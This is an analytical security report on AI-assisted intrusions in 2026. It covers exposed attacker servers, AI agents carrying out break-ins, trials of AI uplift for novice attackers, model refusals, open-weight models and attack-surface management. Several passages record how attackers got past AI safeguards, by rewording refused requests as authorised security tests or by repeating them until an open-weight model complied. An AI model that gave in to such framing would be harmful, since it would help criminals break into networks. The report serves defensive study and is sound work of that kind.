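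Many security scanners identify flaws by CVE number. These flaws have none, so those scanners won't flag the servers, and CISA's KEV catalogue doesn't list the flaws either. An organisation that relies on scanners and the catalogue could have an exploited phone server and receive no warning unless it reads Mitel's advisory or a government alert. Canada's cybersecurity agency issued an alert on 3 December, and NHS England's digital service has warned that it expects more attacks.

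For now, Mitel offers scripts that restrict access to the affected services, and it warns that some functions will stop working while the restrictions are in place. Its instructions for MiCollab are confusing because Mitel tells owners to update to version 10.3 and then run the scripts, even though 10.3.0.18 is on the list of affected versions. KBY Technologies takes this to mean that owners should install the latest release first, and advises them to ask Mitel which release it means.

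## What attackers' own files and logs show

In the Mitel case, investigators could see that the attackers' server had contacted AI services, but not why. Investigators of several other attacks in 2026 had better evidence because the attackers had left their servers open to the internet. Anyone who found one of these servers could download target lists, attack programs, logs and sometimes the attackers' conversations with an AI. Such files also record failed attempts, which victims rarely notice and attackers have no reason to announce.

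### The UAT-10147 server

UAT-10147 is Cisco Talos's name for a Chinese-speaking group that breaks into web servers for money. In August 2026, Talos judged with moderate-to-high confidence that the group was moving from using AI to help with scripts to "semi-autonomous offensive orchestration". Talos had seen signs that the group used AI agents to refine attack programs, work out why those programs failed and automate tasks after a break-in.

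Talos then examined a server that the group had left open. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes 6,360 files, totaling about 15 gigabytes, with lists of 656,857 targets. The logs showed a lot of scanning but much less evidence of successful break-ins.

Talos found strong signs that AI had helped to create 209 of the files, or about 3%. Chen describes the rest as mixed, inconclusive or potentially AI-assisted, so people didn't necessarily write them. Many are files that no one writes by hand, such as logs and recordings of network traffic.

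The figure of 209 is also a judgement, because a script doesn't normally record who wrote it. Unusually thorough comments might suggest that a model wrote the script, but some people comment that thoroughly too, and an attacker can delete the comments. Talos used language models to help sort the files. Chen lists AI authorship among the questions that needed much more human review, because the models were more likely to draw conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

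ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147's Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* reports that the group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used CyberPanel, a program for managing websites. It ran code on 18 Windows servers through a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. It also used an AI-modified version of a public exploit to get past the login of cPanel, another program for managing websites, on 19 servers. On six of those, a further check confirmed that the group could run commands and change passwords.

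All three flaws already had fixes and are in CISA's KEV catalogue. Two date from 2024. The third is probably the cPanel flaw that Shadowserver linked to tens of thousands of compromised servers in April 2026.

The group also attacked five other products, guessed remote-login passwords and checked for flaws in 12 add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. These attempts reached far more systems but produced few confirmed break-ins.

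The group put more effort into a map server belonging to the Vietnamese government. It tried to exploit several flaws, forged login tokens and guessed passwords. Talos confirmed that the group downloaded two packages of map data, which revealed user names, workstation names and file locations. The group then used those names in another round of password guessing. It also spent ten days trying to break a 512-bit encryption key and failed, although researchers first broke a key of that length in 1999.

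AI mainly helped the group try more attacks. With scripts that a model had written or adapted, the group could attack a dozen unrelated products without learning much about each. But the flaws were public, and ready-made attack code would probably have worked on the same servers. The logs show that the group's agents hadn't made getting in easy. This doesn't contradict Talos's August judgement, which was mostly about what the group did after getting in.

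### What a success rate of 0.18% means

The CyberPanel figures allow a simple calculation:

24 ÷ 13,028 ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.18%

The attack worked on only one server in 543, but failed attempts take the attacker almost no effort. A script making one attempt per second would finish the whole list in under four hours and get into a new server about every nine minutes.

The cost of a break-in depends on how the attacker uses AI. If an agent worked on each server separately, at a dollar each, the 24 break-ins would cost $13,028, or $543 apiece. If a model wrote one script for a few dollars and the script made every attempt, each break-in would cost well under a dollar. The scripts and logs on UAT-10147's server suggest that the group mostly used the cheaper method.

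Even $543 might be a good investment if the target is a phone server that the attacker can use for toll fraud.

At the CyberPanel rate, an attacker who tried all 4,000 Switchvox phone systems listed on Shodan would get into about seven. The real number is probably higher, because the Switchvox attacks began only 47 days after the fix became available, while the CyberPanel flaw had been public since 2024.

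The 0.18% rate mostly reflects how many owners on the list hadn't updated their servers. The fix blocked this attack, but any server without it was in serious danger once the script reached it. The rate therefore doesn't give a particular owner's chance of a break-in, and it is a poor measure of the attackers' skill or the AI's.

Both numbers in the calculation are approximate. The count of 24 is more reliable than a raw log because Talos separated confirmed events from successes that the scanning tools had only reported. It could still include decoys, and it would miss any break-in that the logs didn't record. Some of the 13,028 may also have been decoys or switched off.

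The group's three successful attacks account for 61 confirmed server break-ins, fewer than one in 10,000 of the targets on its lists. That fraction can't be used as a success rate, because the group may have only scanned many of those targets without attacking them.

### An agent that exposed its operator's files

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got its evidence because an AI agent made a mistake. After a Chinese-speaking attacker sent it an instruction by chat message, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which exposed logs, attack programs, target lists and access keys to anyone on the internet. The attacker was more careful elsewhere and had emptied some folders after use.

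One log covers a session on 7 May 2026 in which the agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Unit 42 found the attacker's first instruction but no later ones. The agent began with a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it requires settings the target didn't have.

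The agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort and surveyed ten product families for a better target. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because attack code for a flaw in it was popular and the flaw had a CVSS score of 10.0. A search showed 647,017 installations worldwide, including 25,209 in China. The agent sampled about 100 of those in China, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions.

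The n8n flaw had the highest possible severity score, and the program has hundreds of thousands of installations, but the attack needed a form that strangers could use to upload files. One of the three servers had forms, all of which required a login. The agent checked more than 50 others and found nothing it could use, and the log ends there.

The agent checked about 90 n8n servers and found none with settings weak enough to make them vulnerable. Unit 42 thinks it came close, because servers with such settings would have been vulnerable. That is generous, but the agent had checked fewer than 1% of the installations in China and might have found a vulnerable one if it had kept going. Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes seems exaggerated for choosing a flaw and checking 90 addresses, which an ordinary script can do quickly.

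The attacker had more success with conventional methods. In what Unit 42 calls manual campaigns, the attacker took data from three organisations through the NetScaler memory leak that Citrix had disclosed in March, then searched it for session tokens. The attacker also ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a data-analysis tool. Attempts on nine web servers and three VPN gateways had no confirmed result.

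Altogether, Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets and 14 confirmed successes, or about 3%. The true figures may be higher because the attacker had deleted another list of targets before Unit 42 saw the server.

The person and the agent attacked different flaws, so the person was not necessarily better at this than the agent. The NetScaler flaw leaks memory to people without a login, while the agent's targets depended on unusual settings. The agent was partly responsible for that difference because it chose those flaws itself.

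AI may also have helped with the manual campaigns. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in folders for developing exploits. The attacker hadn't kept the conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Codex contributed to the attacks that worked.

### Ransomware affiliates and their agents

Ransomware gangs often leave break-ins to affiliates, criminals who use the gang's software in return for a share of the ransom. SOCRadar, a security company, found seven open servers linked to affiliates of the gangs INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of file-encrypting software, according to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026).

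People were closely involved in the operation that SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) calls AI-driven. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that a person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and that an agent carried the steps out. One server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it as part of an authorised security test.

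The affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations, which is not the number they broke into. Their records mention seven flaws, of which they exploited three, in programs for remote support, device management and web hosting. The web-hosting flaw was the cPanel one that UAT-10147 also used. The affiliates had prepared an attack on a fourth flaw, in a SonicWall remote-access appliance, but SOCRadar found no confirmed break-in through it. For the other three, the records show only attacks that they had developed or noted.

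Once the affiliates were inside a network, reused passwords helped them most. In one case, a single password opened the victim's VPN, servers, remote-management software, backups and security console. An AI agent can try one password on every system, but so can a script. The affiliates also tried to disable security software, with mixed results, according to their logs.

CloudSEK found a similar division of work on an open server belonging to an affiliate of another gang, Rhysida. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that a person chose the targets and approved sensitive actions, while a coding agent gathered information and helped with tools. The agent worked from written notes on each victim, so a new session could continue where the last one had stopped. The operator's rules barred it from testing stolen credentials without permission.

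Much of what this affiliate tried failed:

- It scanned hundreds of thousands of British host names for a flaw in Confluence, the program for internal documents, without a confirmed hit.
- It built an exploit for another product and never found a real target for it.
- It guessed passwords in several waves, none of which produced a valid login.

The attacks that worked used ordinary methods. VPN gateways without a second login step accepted credentials from earlier leaks. A forestry company's internal management service still had its default administrator password. The greatest damage came from an unpatched copy of Metabase, a data-analysis program, because the affiliate could query every database connected to it.

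The affiliate had presumably got into the forestry company's network some other way first, because an internal service should not be reachable from outside. Default passwords therefore matter on internal equipment too, since an agent inside the network can try them on everything it finds.

Other ransomware groups seem to have used agents mostly after someone had arranged access. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the operators gave a coding agent credentials or an existing route into each network. This let the agent skip the stage at which Unit 42's agent had failed. Markovic's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes what is apparently the same group, spelled Aur0ra, letting agents move through victims' networks towards administrator rights.

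In 2026, the security company Bitdefender investigated its first case of an attack that combined human and AI work. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* attributes some parts of the attack to a person at a keyboard and others to an AI agent working in a loop.

Other factors may have contributed more than AI to these gangs' success. The Gentlemen, which suffered a separate leak, had 483 victims in 66 countries in under a year, according to an analysis quoted in Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise*. The analysis attributes the growth to generous pay for affiliates, a steady supply of stolen logins, a rival's leaked playbook and a few open-weight models without safety filters. A gang with the first three might have done nearly as well without the models.

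### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 1 December 2026) gives Microsoft's account of the attack on an internet provider. The account relies on commands that investigators recovered. The investigators have published no conversations between the attackers and an AI.

The attackers used a web application on one of the provider's servers to find the login details for a database. According to The Hacker News, they were reading subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first recovered command. Within 13 minutes they had web shells on three more servers. They were still collecting data while they spread to other machines. The attack lasted a few hours before defenders contained it.

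Database logins failed, a tool for reading results needed repairs, and the servers couldn't connect directly to an outside machine. After each failure, the attackers changed something and tried again. When the direct connections failed, they found another server inside the network that could reach the outside and sent their traffic through it within minutes.

Either an AI agent or a skilled person could have adapted like this. Microsoft's more specific evidence is that the compromised servers communicated with an address hosting a control page for CyberStrikeAI, a tool built for authorised security testing. According to Microsoft, this ties the attack to the tool but doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

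Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes the rerouting as autonomous, which Microsoft's evidence doesn't establish. Decipher does quote Microsoft's warning that the times, like those in the Mitel case, cover only observed activity and not any preparation.

Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, reports that Microsoft also described seven other likely AI-enabled attacks, on targets including governments, retailers and railways. Microsoft could be wrong about AI's role in these, but the attack on the internet provider doesn't seem to have been an isolated case.

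Withdrawing the tools hasn't stopped the attackers. The security company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in September and discontinued its open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. The attackers in the Microsoft case have since replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX, a similar tool. ARTEX's developer had also taken it offline, according to Decipher, but attackers already had copies.

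### What AI companies see

An attacker who uses a commercial model also leaves records with the company that runs it, which can read the attacker's requests and the model's answers. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign that used its Claude models. The Mitel and Microsoft cases both lack records of this kind.

Outsiders usually can't read those conversations, so they have to rely on the company's account of how much the model did alone. The company may also have trouble telling which attacks worked. It needs confirmation from the victim or from the server's replies, because an agent's report of success can be wrong, as ARTEMIS's mistake about default credentials showed.

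In the Unit 42 case, OpenAI confirmed from its own records that its safeguards had refused some requests. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's safety systems had also flagged and disabled an account after repeated attempts. OpenAI believes the account belonged to the attacker.

This probably did little to hinder the attacker, because the agent's attacks already ran on DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks restrictions on Western models likely influenced that choice. OpenAI's records would show the refused requests but not the session in which the agent searched for n8n servers.

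Other attackers have made the same choice. An FBI alert from November 2026, quoted by Decipher, says that attackers using ARTEX relied mostly on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when attackers presented the work as security testing. American companies' misuse reports would miss most of this activity. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with any AI company.

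A fall in misuse reports could mean that attackers are using AI less, or that they have moved to models whose makers don't look for misuse or don't publish what they find.

### How representative the records are

The open servers belonged to people who made a basic mistake, so careless attackers are over-represented. State intelligence services presumably protect their files better than ransomware affiliates do. More careful groups may also be better at breaking in, in which case these logs understate what attackers can do with AI.

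Agents may also distort the sample by exposing the attackers who use them. In the Unit 42 case, an agent exposed the attacker by sharing the wrong folder. If agents often make such mistakes, AI use will be more common among attackers whose servers are found open than among attackers in general. Nobody can tell from these cases what share of all attacks involves AI.

Security companies also choose what to publish. Unit 42's article ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the threats it describes, and an open server with an AI agent on it is more newsworthy than one with ordinary scripts. The reported failures, such as the 13,004 CyberPanel servers that UAT-10147 couldn't break into, are more credible because a company that wanted only to frighten its customers would have left them out.

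Investigators can disagree about basic facts even when they have the attackers' files. Some of the servers in CloudSEK's Rhysida case also appear in a November report by another company, Hunt.io. Hunt.io concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using tools by a Russian author, while CloudSEK argues that the operator was a Russian-speaking Rhysida affiliate. CloudSEK's evidence, which consists of fluent Russian notes and copies of Rhysida's encryption software, seems stronger, though criminals do share servers and tools.

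None of the confirmed break-ins in these accounts involved a phone server. The closest cases are the NetScaler appliances and VPN gateways, which also sit at the edge of a network and accept connections from the internet. UAT-10147's success rate can't be applied directly to phone systems, because it depends on how many owners have installed a particular fix, and nobody has published that figure for phone servers.

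## Whether AI lowers the skill a break-in needs

AI now lets people with little training carry out most stages of a break-in on poorly protected targets. The evidence for this became much stronger during 2026, when people moved from chatbots, which give advice, to agents that do the work themselves. There is less evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers against well-maintained networks, and very little that it helps them avoid detection.

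A break-in requires several different skills. To reach a firm's files through an old phone server, for example, an attacker has to find the server, work out how an unfamiliar product behaves, adapt public attack code to its version and recover when something fails. The attacker then has to move to other machines, preferably without triggering security alerts. Both people and AI models can be good at some of these tasks and bad at others.

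### Six hundred firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, gives the most detailed account of an attacker with limited skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker tried commonly reused passwords on management pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

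The firewalls' settings contained administrator passwords, recoverable passwords for staff who connect from home, and details of the network behind each firewall. The attacker sorted this data using scripts written with AI help, then logged in to the internal networks. The attacker took over the staff directory at several organisations and copied every credential in it. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which suggests preparation for ransomware.

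AWS could judge the attacker's skill because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' settings and source code on an open server. The attacker had used AI services from at least two companies to produce tools, plans, commands and reports. In one case the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach machines that the existing tools couldn't.

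The plans contained accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. According to AWS, the attacker couldn't compile a custom exploit, debug a failed one or improvise. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against patched services and machines without the targeted flaw. The final assessment of one victim called its main systems "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on from such networks to easier ones.

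AWS concludes that an operation this large would previously have required a bigger and more skilled team. This is convincing for the toolkit and the work inside victims' networks, where someone who couldn't debug an exploit still took over staff directories. It is less convincing for the 600 logins, because Mirai's operators were already guessing passwords on a huge scale in 2016. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so we can't compare the success rate with that of other campaigns.

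### People with and without AI

Unlike the firewall case, a randomised trial can show what attackers would have managed without AI, at least if they resemble its participants. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for AISI at RAND, a non-profit research institute. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to attempt three attack chains. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

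AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with a technical background. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. If the trial had 40 novices in each group, and half of them would have finished with or without AI, a gap of at least 18 percentage points would appear by chance about one time in ten. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, so it is weak evidence on whether AI helps novices.

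AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices some basic skills or enough motivation to keep going.

A few months later, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved all of the same challenges, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Using models available to the public in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

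The test doesn't quite support the title, because RAND's researchers ran the agent and no novices took part. One model also saved time by building on what an earlier model had done to the target. But typing a plain request and restarting a stuck program are easy, so most people who can install the agent could probably do the same against targets like these, which had no active defenders.

The human can even limit what the AI achieves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest. The 17 challenges were new, so no model could have seen the answers. Less skilled players wrote poor instructions, and some kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same challenges without human guidance.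 The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model fees.

In this contest, experience with AI partly made up for limited security knowledge. People who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot got competitive scores, while people who knew a fair amount about hacking but had little experience with AI solved few challenges. With only 41 participants, some of these groups must have been very small.

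The training company Hack The Box ran a much larger contest in November 2025, with 36 challenges over three days, and published the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. Averaged across the challenges, the 120 teams using AI agents had a solve rate 3.2 times that of the 958 teams without them. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69, but those using AI finished challenges about four times as fast. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI solved 32.

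These teams chose whether to use agents, so the ones that did may have been better to begin with. Hack The Box also sells the kind of training its report recommends.

In Hack The Box's figures, teams with AI had their largest advantage in solve rate when weaker teams were included. On the easiest challenges, teams with AI succeeded 42.6% of the time, against 19.1% for teams without it. The trade press article *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) made the results sound worse for beginners than they were, reporting weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Hack The Box is concerned that beginners solve more without learning to check the answers. That is a problem for an employer who wants to train staff, but less of one for a criminal, who mostly needs the attack to work.

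### Which skills AI replaces

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is a trial that measured a single skill, understanding an unfamiliar program without its source code. In it, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs written for the study, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The researchers scored how much each person understood and divided the score by the time taken.

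With AI, the novices' rate rose about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute (the percentage is calculated from unrounded rates). This left no statistically detectable difference between them and the experts, who gained little from AI. But AI didn't help every novice. Nine of the ten slowest people working with AI were novices.

Experts with AI got through standard algorithms much faster but were much slower on two pieces of custom code. Three participants reported a flaw that didn't exist because the AI had suggested it. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, and current models should invent fewer flaws.

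Putting the trials together with the earlier tests and recovered files gives a different answer for each skill:

| Skill | Most relevant evidence | Does AI replace expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Unit 42's agent picked products and located installations unaided | Yes, though scanners had already made this easy |
| Understanding an unfamiliar product | Novices in the study by Basque and colleagues reached experts' rates | Largely, but less well for custom code |
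| Adapting public attack code | CVE-Genie reproduced 51% of published flaws | Largely, when the software is available to practise on |
| Recovering from errors | RAND's agents finished chains that people with chatbots could not | Yes for recent agents, poorly for chatbots |
| Moving through a network | Agents completed AISI's simulated company networks | Largely, if nobody is watching |
| Avoiding detection | Few tests include anyone trying to detect the agent | Unknown |

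Much public attack code is worthless, which makes it harder for a beginner to use. VulnCheck's researchers review thousands of published demonstrations a year, and Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written ones are now common for prominent flaws. They most often reject a submission because it contains no attack code. A novice used to need some expertise to tell real code from fake, but an AI agent can test the code on a practice copy of the target system or write its own.

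The most important change is probably that agents can recover from errors on their own. A chatbot can explain an error message, but only if the person notices the error, copies the relevant part and understands the reply. The firewall attacker had good plans but still got stuck on errors. An agent reads the error and tries something else without being asked, so it matters much less if the person can't debug.

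The available cases give mixed evidence on whether AI helps unskilled attackers avoid detection. The Mitel attackers deleted log entries and sent stolen data out in small pieces, but investigators don't know whether AI helped with either. People who have several zero-days are also probably not beginners. The firewall attacker and the attacker that Unit 42 studied both exposed their own files. An agent might well be able to hide its activity if told to, but a novice may not think to ask, and staying hidden matters little on a phone server that nobody monitors.

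### Objections

On equipment with default passwords, AI makes more difference after the login than before it. Default passwords never required any skill to guess, and Mirai's operators had already automated the guessing. Toll fraud may not require any skill after the login either, since someone who can place calls through the server has little left to do. But an intruder who wants to steal files or demand a ransom has to know what to do next, and most people who can guess a password don't know how to take over a staff directory.

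The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is another reason for doubt. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic, citing VulnCheck, reported that that share had stayed near 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 for the year, more than twice the total for 2025. If AI were turning novices into capable attackers, one might expect the share to rise.

But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. Much of the increase in recorded flaws comes from researchers using AI to search code, and attackers may never use many of the flaws this turns up. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them.

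Other counts show smaller increases in exploitation. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue rose 37%. By that measure, the share of published flaws that were exploited fell by about a third. Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited.

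Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have fixes, not to more zero-days, and thinks AI may be helping them analyse the patches. Such help is what we would expect from the controlled tests, but Google presents it only as a possibility.

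These figures count flaws and don't measure attackers' skill, so a flaw counts the same whether one expert or a thousand novices exploit it. They also leave out attacks that don't use a flaw, such as those on the 600 firewalls or a break-in to a phone server using its factory password.

Attackers with AI have also failed against well-maintained systems, though this doesn't help owners who neglect their equipment. The firewall attacker failed repeatedly against such systems, and Chen found far more scanning than confirmed break-ins in UAT-10147's logs.

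Only some of the causes of these failures are likely to last. A better model may fix a script that the attacker can't debug, but if a service has the relevant patch or refuses the connection, the model has to find a different way in, and there may not be one. The firewall campaign ended in February 2026, well before newer models compromised AISI's hardest simulated network, so an attacker with the same limited ability would probably get further today.

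AI can help inexperienced defenders too. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 34 people look for phishing emails and 24 look for intrusions. With AI help, the first group raised fewer false alarms and the second missed fewer intrusions. A small firm without security staff could benefit, but only if someone there already checks the phone server's records.

### Novices, experts and obscure products

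The claim that AI lowers the skill barrier can mean several things, one of which is that novices can do more than before. There is good evidence for this when the target is vulnerable and undefended. RAND's two studies show how quickly the benefit grew, from small and uncertain with 2025 chatbots to complete attack chains with agents available to anyone a few months later. The firewall case shows that at least one real attacker of modest ability got results, even with AI that left them much of the work.

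Experts may also be able to do more per hour. Hack The Box's fourfold speed advantage among top teams supports this, as does UAT-10147's use of AI-written scripts to attack a dozen unrelated products. Basque and colleagues found no gain for experts, but that is limited evidence against the claim because reading a program is a small part of an attack and the models were older. The attacker in Unit 42's case, a self-described security researcher, left one agent to search for targets while running other attacks by hand. That agent didn't break into anything, but it took up very little of the attacker's time. The claim is probably true, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the gain in real attacks.

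The most important possibility for owners of old phone systems is that obscure products will lose the protection of being little studied. A product with a few hundred installations may be full of flaws that nobody has looked for, because finding them isn't worth an expert's time. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 80 hours to find a flaw that works on 30 reachable machines. The research costs about $267 per break-in. If an agent can find the same flaw for $50, the research costs less than $2 per break-in, and the product becomes an attractive target.

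The evidence that AI lowers the skill a break-in needs is indirect. According to Hinton, Talos attributes much of the surge in recorded flaws to AI working through old code. AI clearly makes neglected software easier to examine, then, but in the study by Basque and colleagues it helped least with custom code. An agent may also be unable to get a copy of a discontinued phone server to practise on.

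Obscurity is not a reliable defense for old equipment. Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That is reassuring for supported products, because their makers can fix the flaws it finds, but if a product's maker has gone out of business, every newly found flaw stays unfixed.

### Refusals and downloadable models

AI companies can make models refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts, so refusals seriously slowed about one in five participants with AI. The firewall attacker still got extensive help from commercial services, and ransomware affiliates got past refusals by describing their attacks as authorised tests.

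Refusals may still do more to stop novices than experts. An expert can usually do without the refused step or ask for it in harmless-sounding pieces, while a novice may not know which part of the request triggered the refusal. Some students in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied said refusals were the most frustrating part of using AI. Closing an attacker's account also causes some delay, but the attacker can switch to another company's model.

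These controls work much less well for open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can't monitor or ban people who run a model on their own machines, and that these users can often easily undo its training to refuse. One such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. A long attempt to break into a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

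Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did better. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that the model completed the same 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying.

For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. This should be harder to reverse than a refusal, because the model never learned the material. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

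The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Much of the skill needed to exploit software is probably ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time. A developer may not be able to remove much more hacking ability without making the model worse at legitimate work.

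Attackers can also choose a different model. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, so one company's restraint makes little difference unless its competitors hold back too. Someone with enough money could also train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing material.

Few novices could do that. Few could even run the model at home, because it has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most would have to pay a company that hosts it. Like the original developer, hosting companies can monitor use and close accounts, so those that choose to monitor could still stop some of the least skilled attackers.

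## External attack-surface management: finding and ranking what is exposed

Owners of phone servers can usually decide which of their machines strangers can reach, even though they can't control which models attackers use. External attack-surface management is the routine for doing this. The individual tasks are dull and mostly easy, but it is hard to get somebody to repeat them for years, especially for equipment that a contractor installed and nobody in the building understands.

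### The cycle

A hypothetical housing association has six offices. In 2017 a contractor installed a phone server at one of them and gave it a separate broadband line so that calls wouldn't compete with office traffic. The contractor also opened the server's management page to the internet so that technicians could fix faults remotely. Another company has since bought the contractor, and the association's IT staff have never logged in to the server.

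| Step | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| List known names and addresses | IT staff, with help from accounts | Every quarter, and with each new line or supplier |
| Discover unknown ones | A scanning service | Weekly or continuously |
| Establish who owns each system | The IT manager | As soon as something new turns up |
| Identify product and version | Whoever runs the system | On discovery and after each update |
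| Check for weak logins | The owner, or a tester with written permission | At installation and after contractor visits |
| Rank | Whoever is responsible for security | Weekly, and whenever a maker reports attacks |
| Fix | IT staff or the contractor | By the deadline that the ranking sets |
| Verify from outside | Someone other than the person who made the fix | After each fix, then weekly |

The quarterly review copies a rule that requires US federal agencies to confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter (CISA, 2026). The weekly scan matches the frequency of the reports that CISA's scanning service sends. The other intervals are judgments about what is reasonable for an organisation of this size.

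The IT staff would start their list with the website, the mail server and the six office connections. They would probably leave out the phone server, because the facilities manager pays for telephones. Accounts staff can be more useful than engineers at this stage, since a monthly bill for a seventh broadband line suggests that something is plugged into it.

A scanning service starts from the list and searches public records of website certificates for other names under the same domain. It looks up the address behind each name, then repeats the process with whatever it finds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tried ten of these products with 27 organisations. *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (NCSC, 2025) reports that one charity had listed a domain and a single subdomain, and that the product it tried found nearly 250 active subdomains. A large company learned of more than 70 new addresses,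 44% more than it had listed.

Most of these methods depend on names, and the phone server may not have one. If technicians reach it by typing its IP address, and the line is registered to a broadband company, there may be no public record connecting it with the housing association. None of the organisations in the trials complained that a product had missed a machine they knew about, but they wouldn't have noticed if it had missed one they had forgotten. When the NCSC compared products, each usually found some assets that the other had missed. The free service described in CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* covers static public IPv4 addresses, so it could miss a phone server on a cheap line whose address changes.

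Someone then has to work out who is responsible for each machine. The NCSC saw customers struggle to act on findings when a product didn't explain how it had linked a machine to them. The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* tells public bodies to name a person who will receive, review and act on scan results. For a phone server, this person often works for the contractor. After Mitel's December 2026 warning, ThreatRoundup advised owners to list any affected systems that their phone provider manages and to ask the provider in writing when it had applied the protection. When the housing association tries to ask, it might find that the company it signed with no longer exists.

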